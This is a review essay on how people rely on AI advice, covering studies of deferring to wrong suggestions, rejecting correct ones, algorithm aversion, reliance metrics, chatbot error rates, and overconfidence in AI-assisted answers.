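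Both groups had AI advice, so on the three flawed cases the second group got bad advice and also missed the good advice the first group received. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each, or whether the bad advice made the doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so the second group had missed errors they could have caught.

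*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included unaided doctors and used mistakes that the AI made by itself. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of those, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 (57%).

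The assistant also ran unseen in the background of the other 120 consultations, where it was wrong 47 times. The doctors, who could not see its suggestions, still made the same mistake in 19 of those cases, or 40%. So most of the 57% may be errors that the doctors would have made anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 points could be due to chance (p = .09), though with so few cases the true effect could also be large. Overall the assistant helped, raising the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62% to 75%. (One of the authors works for the company that makes it.)

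An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a much larger drop in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This comparison again lacks unaided readings, so it shows how closely the ratings followed the suggestions but not how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone.

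### What makes the rate vary

The table gives the rates that come closest to answering the question in the heading.

| Experiment | Task | How often the advice was wrong | How often people followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, plain advice | Law-school reasoning questions, answered alone first | About half, as intended | 56%, leaving out people who already agreed with it |
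| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Trick questions with an optional chatbot | About half | 80% of the times they asked |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | The last of five choices between cars | 27 of 51 people | 100% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Difficult simulated consultations | 51 of 140 consultations | 57%, against 40% who made the same error unprompted |

**Difficulty.** People defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That fits the car buyers, who would have had to leave the tool to check a cargo figure. Making a task harder in other ways may not have the same effect. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice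 about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

People already get most easy cases right without help, so correct advice can improve their accuracy only slightly, but wrong advice can still lead them into errors. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised doctors' accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. However, they ranked the cases by how well the unaided doctors had done on them, so some cases will have counted as hard or easy by chance, which exaggerates the contrast.

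**Stakes.** In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the other participants, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). They seem to have judged the advice better as well as being more cautious. Their sensitivity ($d'$), a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others.

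But the same rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles even without help. On the one question that each person had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% with rewards and feedback and 42% without. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 46% and 31%, about 19 and 12 points below each group's unaided level. The difference between those two drops is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the immediate feedback on the chatbot's mistakes, which people rarely get outside a laboratory.

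Knowing that an AI adviser is poor seems to help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people judged from game-show transcripts whether contestants were lying. Low-quality AI advice made them perform worse than they did unaided, but they recovered once they learned how accurate the AI was.

Evidence conflicts on whether people rely less on wrong AI advice when they answer first. A *Nature Medicine* study led by Orson Xu tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on diagnosing skin conditions. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Xu's department, reports that both groups deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026)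 compared the two orders directly and found no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance.

Bo and colleagues' 56% and Shaw and Nave's 80% are not directly comparable, because only the 56% figure excludes people who already agreed with the advice.

**Asking for advice.** Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they asked it on only 53% of the questions where it was set to be wrong. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such questions, roughly half the rate for questions where they asked. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and its errors made no detectable difference to their accuracy. People who ask are also likely to be the ones who don't know the answer, so they have little to check the advice against. A tool that shows everyone its answer also reaches people who would never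 have asked, and they might be harder to mislead. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to requested or unrequested advice.

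## How often do people reject AI advice that is right?

In the experiments described so far, the share of right advice that people rejected ranged from 7% to 70%. Schemmer and colleagues' participants, who answered before they saw the advice, kept their own answer 70% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Bo and colleagues' participants ignored 34% of the helpful advice on the reasoning questions. Shaw and Nave's participants, who chose when to consult the chatbot, went against only 7% of its right answers in the first experiment. But that 7% is a share of all the chatbot's right answers, including those given to people who would have been right anyway. If about half would have been wrong alone, as people without the chatbot were, they rejected roughly 13% of the right answers they needed. Even so, people who ask for advice seem much more willing to take it than people who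 have just committed to an answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on this error began with statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that formulas predicted better than human experts, but many people still preferred the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a model's past performance makes people reject it. In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well MBA students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, a second saw their own forecasts and the results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

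The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in three further experiments. In two of these, which were on airline traffic, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

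Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got 2. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in themselves. The effect was not always large. Among people in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

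*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. The researchers asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off his actual weight) and let them revise their guesses. People moved 45% of the way to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The preference also held for predicting song charts and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the attraction result, and the average prediction was in the wrong direction.

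Both findings can be true because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people respond after seeing a machine make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants saw no record of its performance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who saw no such record also preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the model would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any results, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

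Preferring an algorithm's advice to a stranger's is also compatible with using too little of it. The advice about the photograph was almost perfect, and people still moved less than halfway. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, so the best policy was to adopt its answer outright. They moved 34% of the way. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who received the same algorithmic advice. (That comparison rests on three forecasts, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that happened.)

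An average movement of 34% may include people who didn't move at all. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that statistical models allowing for such people fitted the data better than models in which everyone adjusts smoothly. Telling a person who never updates that an AI is very sure of its answer may achieve little, and with some advice it may backfire. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people strayed further from an AI's prediction that a statement was deceptive when the AI was more confident, but they did not do this with predictions that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they strayed further if it was the less accurate of two AI models, which may be reasonable.

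### What a gap between the AI and its users can prove

Another way to look for rejected advice is to compare an AI's accuracy alone with the accuracy of people using it. Suppose people see exactly the answers on which the AI is graded. Then

$$A - T = r - w$$

where $A$ is the AI's accuracy, $T$ is the accuracy of people using it, $r$ is the share of cases in which the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong, and $w$ is the share in which the AI was wrong and the person was right. Someone who copies every answer scores exactly $A$. Over-reliance therefore can't pull people below the AI, and if they do fall below it, they must have lost right answers that it gave them. The gap is a minimum, because each AI error that people correct hides one right answer that they lost.

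Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment with fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. People using the AI therefore answered wrongly where it was right on at least 4% of all reviews. That figure would be 10% if they also corrected the AI's errors on 6% of reviews. In the same set-up with photographs of birds and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

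Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than people, the shortfall was 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the shortfall of 0.54 is hard to explain unless people did not follow a good deal of correct advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the results for reviews and birds, but they did not test it. Their analysis also does not separate advice that people rejected from advice they misread or never used.

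### Right answers that never reached the user

The formula doesn't work for chatbots, because a chatbot answers whatever the user typed, which may be very different from the question researchers tested it on. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind in late 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The median score was 76% for the physicians who could use it and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance.

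Some of the missing 16 points may be good suggestions that doctors dismissed, but other explanations are possible. Goh and colleagues point to prompting as one. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it less than once a month or never. The scoring also rewarded people for listing the evidence for and against each of three diagnoses. A model can fill in such a form without tiring, but a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave parts of it blank. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not test whether doctors dismissed correct suggestions. Physicians also don't always resist GPT-4's help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients than those without it.

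For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three LLMs given the full scenarios named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same LLMs did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using whatever source they liked. The LLMs named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of their conversations with users. About half of the drop in accuracy therefore happened before there was a right answer to reject, often because people left out facts that the LLM needed. The other half happened after the LLM had given a right answer, but it often named several conditions, and a user who picks the wrong one has not simply rejected its advice.

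People can also miss right advice by not looking at it. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, asked people who worked in legal functions to check claims about confidentiality agreements, with seven minutes for each. They could press a button to see a language model's prediction and its confidence. On a 100-point accuracy score, people scored 9.6 to 18.5 points below the model alone, depending on what else the screen offered. When the model was right, they failed to give the right answer 13% to 24% of the time.

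But in the three versions of the task where the researchers counted, people never revealed the prediction for 37% to 45% of the claims. Unseen predictions could account for every right answer lost in those versions, though they probably don't. The researchers had also delayed the button to make people think first. The confidence scores gave people little reason to defer, since Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found no correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

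*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites that study as evidence that people hesitate to accept predictions much more accurate than their own. The study does show that people with access to a better model did worse than the model, but it can't show how much better the model was than people working alone, because only five people tried the task unaided, on two claims each. All five were right about the short contract, and four were right about the long one.

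In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 29% of answers were wrong on the questions where the chatbot was set to be right. People who consulted it seldom went against its right answers, so by a rough estimate, rejected advice accounts for only about 4 of those 29 percentage points. The other 25 come from questions on which people didn't consult it. A warning against distrusting the chatbot would not help someone who doesn't ask because they think they already know the answer.

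### Doubting a stronger model

Yazan and colleagues' own experiment used a newer model, GPT-4.1, and displayed its answer on the screen where nobody could miss it. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). The chatbot was right on half the questions, and people could look things up anywhere. When the chatbot was right, a typical participant ended up with its answer to a typical question about three quarters of the time, according to the fitted statistical model. Because there were only six questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to over 90%.

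People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. A rise of one standard deviation in this difficulty rating cut the odds of a correct final answer by about four fifths when the chatbot was right, and multiplied them by about 2.5 when it was wrong. Across all questions, higher ratings were associated with slightly lower accuracy.

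Yazan and colleagues conclude that people rejected right answers because they underestimated the chatbot. However, participants rated the difficulty after they had answered. Someone who finds a website that contradicts the chatbot may reject its answer and then decide that the question was too hard for it. The researchers also count people with little trust in AI as under-relying when they always check websites and prefer what they find there. Checking takes time, but it is a mistake about the advice only if the person discards a better answer.

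### Why this error gets less attention, and why its cost grows

Yazan and colleagues call under-reliance understudied. One reason is that it is harder to measure than over-reliance. To study over-reliance, researchers can plant an error and count how many people repeat it. To count rejected good advice, they need to know that the person saw the advice, that it was right and that the person would have been wrong without it. Comparing only final scores, as Goh and colleagues did, establishes none of these for any single case. Blame probably matters too, because people see an AI failure when somebody repeats a chatbot's mistake, but ordinary human error when somebody ignores its correct advice.

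Rejecting advice does more harm as the advice gets better, because people who reject it just as often lose more right answers and avoid fewer wrong ones. People's habits may change as models improve, though. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, and better models make fewer errors. But in the airline experiments, people who had watched a model make mistakes remained reluctant to use it, even though its error was about half their own. Logg and colleagues' professionals were the most dismissive of advice, and hospitals and governments usually put professionals in charge of checking an AI's work.

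## When is wrong reliance a mistake by the user?

Someone who accepts wrong advice may still be following a sensible rule. A person who can't tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones does best to always follow whichever is right more often, the AI or themselves. If that is the AI, they will repeat every error it makes and get the worst possible score for over-reliance.

### The arithmetic of always following

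If an AI gets 90 of 100 two-option questions right, a user alone would get 60 right, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 54 questions and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 42, and the AI is right on 36 of those, or about 86%. A user who always follows the AI scores 90% but has a relative self-reliance of zero, because they follow its wrong advice on all 6 questions that only they would have got right.

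Resisting now and then lowers the score, though it may feel more prudent. A user who resists a random fifth of the disagreements loses 7.2 right answers on average and avoids 1.2 wrong ones, which brings the score down to 84%. Even a user with some skill at spotting bad advice may lower the score by resisting, because helpful advice outnumbers harmful advice six to one here. Resisting raises the score only if the user resists harmful advice at more than six times the rate of helpful advice.

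| What the user does | Score | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Resists a random fifth of disagreements | 84% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Resists 40% of harmful and 10% of helpful advice | 89% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The user in the last row has a $d'$ of about 1.0, compared with 0.26 for Bo and colleagues' participants who got plain advice on the reasoning questions. The appropriate reliance ratio also favours this user over the one who always follows, even though always following gets more answers right. (The same skill could beat 90% if the user resisted only the few answers that looked most clearly wrong.)

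The conclusion reverses if the AI gets only 50 questions right. The user and the AI then disagree on 50 questions, and the AI is right on 20 of those, or 40%. The user should ignore the AI and score 60% instead of 50%. Whether their errors are independent affects how often they disagree, but not which source the user should follow, because on two-option questions the AI is right in most disagreements whenever its overall accuracy is higher than the user's.

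Real participants do lose points by going against advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, which means that always following it would have scored 75%. Average scores in the four versions of the experiment ranged from 62% to 67%. People went against wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice (39% compared with 28%), but because right advice was three times as common, they needed to go against wrong advice at three times the rate to match the 75% score.

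The usual rates would make over-reliance look like the bigger problem in that experiment, since people went along with 61% of the wrong advice and rejected only 28% of the right advice. But there was much more right advice to reject. Rejecting right advice accounted for 20.8% of all judgments, and going along with wrong advice for 15.3%. (The researchers didn't ask for a first answer, so some of those who went along with the advice would have said the same thing without it.)

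### Grading the strategy instead of the outcome

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that researchers should stop grading reliance by its outcome. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the treatment then happened to fail. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would make following the advice right for one application and wrong for the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

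Their alternative is "strategy-graded reliance", which is appropriate when a person follows the AI because it is more likely to be right than they are. A person who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has relied appropriately, even when the AI is wrong. This is a better test of whether the user made a mistake, but whether the AI counts as more likely to be right depends on what the user knows. They might know only the AI's past record, or also that it tends to fail on cases like this one.

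Many experiments don't even show participants the AI's past record. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, had no way of knowing at the start how often the chatbot would be wrong. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call people's decisions biased if they score those decisions using information they never gave the participants. Participants may do badly because they made a reasonable guess about the chatbot that happened to be false.

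### Separating how often people follow from when they follow

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of a good strategy into a measure. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's, and compare four scores:

- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
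- $R$, the benchmark, is the best expected score for an ideal user who chooses case by case, using everything visible in each case.
- $R^m$ is the best score for an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The gap between $R$ and $B$ then splits into two losses, both expressed as a share of what choosing case by case could add to the baseline:

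$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from following too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following on the wrong occasions.

Suppose 7 of the same 42 disagreements concern recent news, where the user is right on 5 and the AI on 2. On the other 35, the AI is right on 34. An ideal user resists only on the news questions and scores 93%. Someone who always follows the AI scores the baseline of 90%, and the 3 points they lose are all reliance loss. Someone who resists 7 disagreements at random scores only 85%. Because they follow the AI as often as the ideal user does, their 8-point loss is entirely discrimination loss.

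The person who always follows the AI is over-relying by Guo and colleagues' definition, because they follow it more often than the ideal user would. But if they didn't know that the AI was weak on recent news, they did as well as they could. Their discrimination loss is zero only because they never tried to tell cases apart. So the framework shows what a better-informed user could gain, but not whether this user made a mistake.

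The same behaviour can need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was much better than the participants. Always following the AI would have worked almost as well as ideal case-by-case choices, and participants did worse than that under almost every form of AI assistance. They also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which an AI about as accurate as the participants helped with LSAT questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this explained very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

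The discrimination loss in the main analysis includes some loss that no participant could have avoided, because the benchmark treats the right answer to each question in the data as already known. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser benchmark that grouped similar cases, and report the same conclusions.

### What artificial error rates can show

The rational rule for relying on AI advice depends on how accurate the AI is, and experimenters often set that accuracy themselves. Bo and colleagues, Yazan and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave all aimed for advice that was wrong about half the time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, because following good advice is usually rational. The AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) were more accurate,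 giving correct advice 71% and 64% of the time.

Researchers have a good reason to include so many errors. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred questions, they need thousands of answers to learn what people do when it fails. Fixing the advice at 50% or even 0% accuracy cleanly tests whether people can recognise wrong advice. It doesn't show how often people are harmed in ordinary use, because the researcher chose how often they see an error.

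Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how much the chatbot's accuracy matters. People gained 25 points when the chatbot was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. Because it was wrong about half the time, the net gain was only around 5 points. If people had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the net gain would have been about 21 points, and errors would have reduced it by only 1.4 points. However, people might behave differently with a better chatbot, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes them as writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational".

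### How often are current chatbots wrong?

No study here measured errors on a representative sample of the questions people ask chatbots every day. The nearest evidence comes from tests on particular subjects, where error rates are often substantial.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on Google's FACTS benchmark of factual reliability, the best result of any model tested, according to *Google reveals that leading AI chatbots still fail 30% of the time* (Çıtak, 2025). That result is now a year old. More recently, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

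An answer with one error can still be good advice. If each answer made ten separate claims and each claim had a 4.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of answers would contain an error, even though more than 95% of the claims would be right. The error matters only if it is in the part the user acts on.

Health answers look worse. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers from five chatbots in a study were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives the exact figure as 49.6%, based on ratings by two experts in each subject. BeSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) replaces "problematic" with "wrong" in its headline, although an answer can be problematic because it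 is incomplete. The same article calls the study a stress test and gives the example of a cancer patient asking which alternative clinics can successfully treat the disease. Results on such questions are a poor guide to how often chatbots err on ordinary ones, such as how long to rest a sprained ankle.

The primary care trial described earlier is closer to real use, though its users were clinicians. In that trial, experts approved of about 92% of the LLM's outputs.

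Even with a good estimate of the AI's accuracy, users also need to estimate their own, since the rule compares the two. A chatbot that is right 69% of the time is worth following for someone who would otherwise be right half the time, but not for someone who would be right 80% of the time. The estimate also has to be of the AI's accuracy on the question as the user puts it, which Bean and colleagues found can be much lower than its accuracy on a full description of the problem.

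### When following stops being sensible

Accuracy varies widely between chatbots and between types of question. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT scored 91.1% for factual accuracy and Grok 57.1%, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The chatbots' error rate was 26% on "evergreen" questions, which don't depend on the latest news, and 44% on breaking news. If answers are treated as simply right or wrong, someone who would be wrong 35% of the time on both kinds of question should follow the chatbots on evergreen questions and trust themselves on breaking news. They only need to recognize the kind of question, not judge each answer. Fok and Weld compare this to experienced photographers, who use a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow.

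Users can exploit such patterns only if the patterns are stable enough to learn. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false stories before and after it published corrections. After one correction, one Gemini model gave the right answer while two others still got it wrong. After another, Grok dropped its original error but made a new one. It seems harsh to blame users for not predicting such inconsistent results.

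The arithmetic so far also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with the 90% AI, following the AI helps in 36 disagreements and hurts in 6. If a wrong answer from the AI would do more than six times as much harm as a wrong answer from the user, the user should keep their own answer, even though the AI is far more accurate. This could easily happen if the AI recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the user's own plan was to take nothing and call a pharmacist.

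The simple rule also leaves out the option of checking, for example by calling the pharmacist, which users outside an experiment can usually do. In the example, the AI is wrong in one disagreement out of seven, so if a check always reveals the right answer, users should check every disagreement whenever avoiding one error is worth the trouble of seven checks. That is clearly true for legal citations but not for film recommendations. The lawyers who filed the invented cases made a mistake even if their chatbot was usually right, because looking up six cases takes little time and a false citation in court is serious.

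The best evidence that people make real mistakes comes from cases where they had good reason to doubt the advice but followed it anyway, as Klingbeil and colleagues' participants did in the money game. The case is less clear for Shaw and Nave's participants who received rewards and feedback. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but those who used the chatbot regularly averaged about 63% across right and wrong advice, roughly what people with the same rewards and feedback scored without it (64%). These regular users were selective enough that using a poor adviser didn't lower their scores much, though it apparently didn't raise them either.

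A poor track record doesn't always stop people from relying on an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants still ended up with an LLM's answer 61% of the time after feedback showed them that its previous four answers were all wrong.

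## Do people know whether their AI-assisted answers are right?

A chatbot's wrong answer does less harm if the person suspects it may be wrong, because they can check it before acting on it. In most experiments, people are far too confident in their AI-assisted answers. But people also overrate the answers they reach alone, so only a comparison with unaided people can show whether AI causes the overconfidence. The results of that comparison vary with the kind of question.

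### Twenty law-school problems

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, which Bo and colleagues also used. Each problem appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, and participants had to send at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

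They got 12.98 right on average. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, and 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for an earlier study averaged 9.45. The chatbot therefore seems to have added about 3.5 points. But participants thought they had got 16.50 right on average, about 3.5 more than they did. The paper's abstract rounds the gain down to three and the overestimate up to four, although the two are almost identical. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score.

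The second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without. The researchers promised everyone an extra 50 pence if their estimate came close to their actual score.

| | Score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 | .62 |
| With ChatGPT, second study | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 | .62 |
| Without AI, second study | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 | .61 |

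In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people with it. That result doesn't support the title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study seemed to show more overestimation with AI, but only compared with people whom other researchers had tested years before. The second study's comparison isn't perfect either, because the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The promised payment doesn't seem to have helped, since the ChatGPT group overestimated by at least as much as in the first study.

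The ChatGPT group did know less about their errors in one sense, because they were unaware of a larger share of them. They thought they got about 3 problems wrong but actually got nearly 7 wrong, while people without AI thought they got about 6 wrong but actually got 10 wrong. Both groups underestimated their errors by about four, but that was more than half of the ChatGPT group's total.

The last column of the table measures discrimination, or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of .5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People using AI had an AUC of .62, so they could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and people without AI did no better.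 In the second study, average confidence with ChatGPT was 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. Rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would find errors only slightly faster than rechecking at random.

### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

Usually the people who do worst at a task overestimate their performance the most, and the people who do best may underestimate theirs. This is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists who described it in 1999. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect disappeared when people used AI.

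Their evidence comes from a statistical model. Write $\theta$ for a person's skill, on a scale where $\Phi(\theta)$ is the share of problems they can expect to get right. The model assumes that the share they think they got right is, on average,

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a bias that everyone in the group shares, and $\sigma$ is what the researchers call metacognitive noise. If $\sigma$ is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount on the skill scale. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the division brings people's estimates closer together, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones. In the first study, $\sigma$ was 1.78 for people without AI and 1.01 for people with it. In the second, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, though the 1.13 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

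The effect also looks smaller in the raw scores, but it is still there. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 problems right and overestimated their score by 4.5, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and overestimated by 1.7. The lowest scorers also overestimated significantly more in the second study, though the difference was only about half as large with ChatGPT as without it ($d$ = 0.73 and 1.42, in standard deviations). Luck alone produces some of this pattern, because people who score low through bad luck have no reason to lower their estimates. The model is meant to correct for this, so it may well be more reliable than the raw scores.

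Even if the effect did disappear, weak performers may not have become more self-aware. With ChatGPT, more than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, so there were fewer differences in performance to misjudge. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how they had done.

### People who say they understand AI

The AI users also filled in a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them well. It covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Fernandes and colleagues report that users with higher scores tended to assess their own performance less accurately.

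People who rated their technical understanding highly expected higher scores but did not get them. Self-rated technical understanding had a correlation with overestimation of .21 in the first study and .20 in the second. A correlation of .2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, so it is a poor predictor of how much any individual will overestimate. Critical appraisal correlated significantly with overestimation only in the second study (.14), and practical application did not in either.

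The questionnaire also asks people to rate their own knowledge. Someone who overrates their understanding of AI will probably overrate how many problems they solved, and that alone could produce the correlation, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers would have to test people's knowledge to find out whether knowledge itself makes them overconfident.

### When "I don't know" disappears

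People can also show that they know they might be wrong by declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always say that they didn't know. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, but the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model would fail on them. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically.

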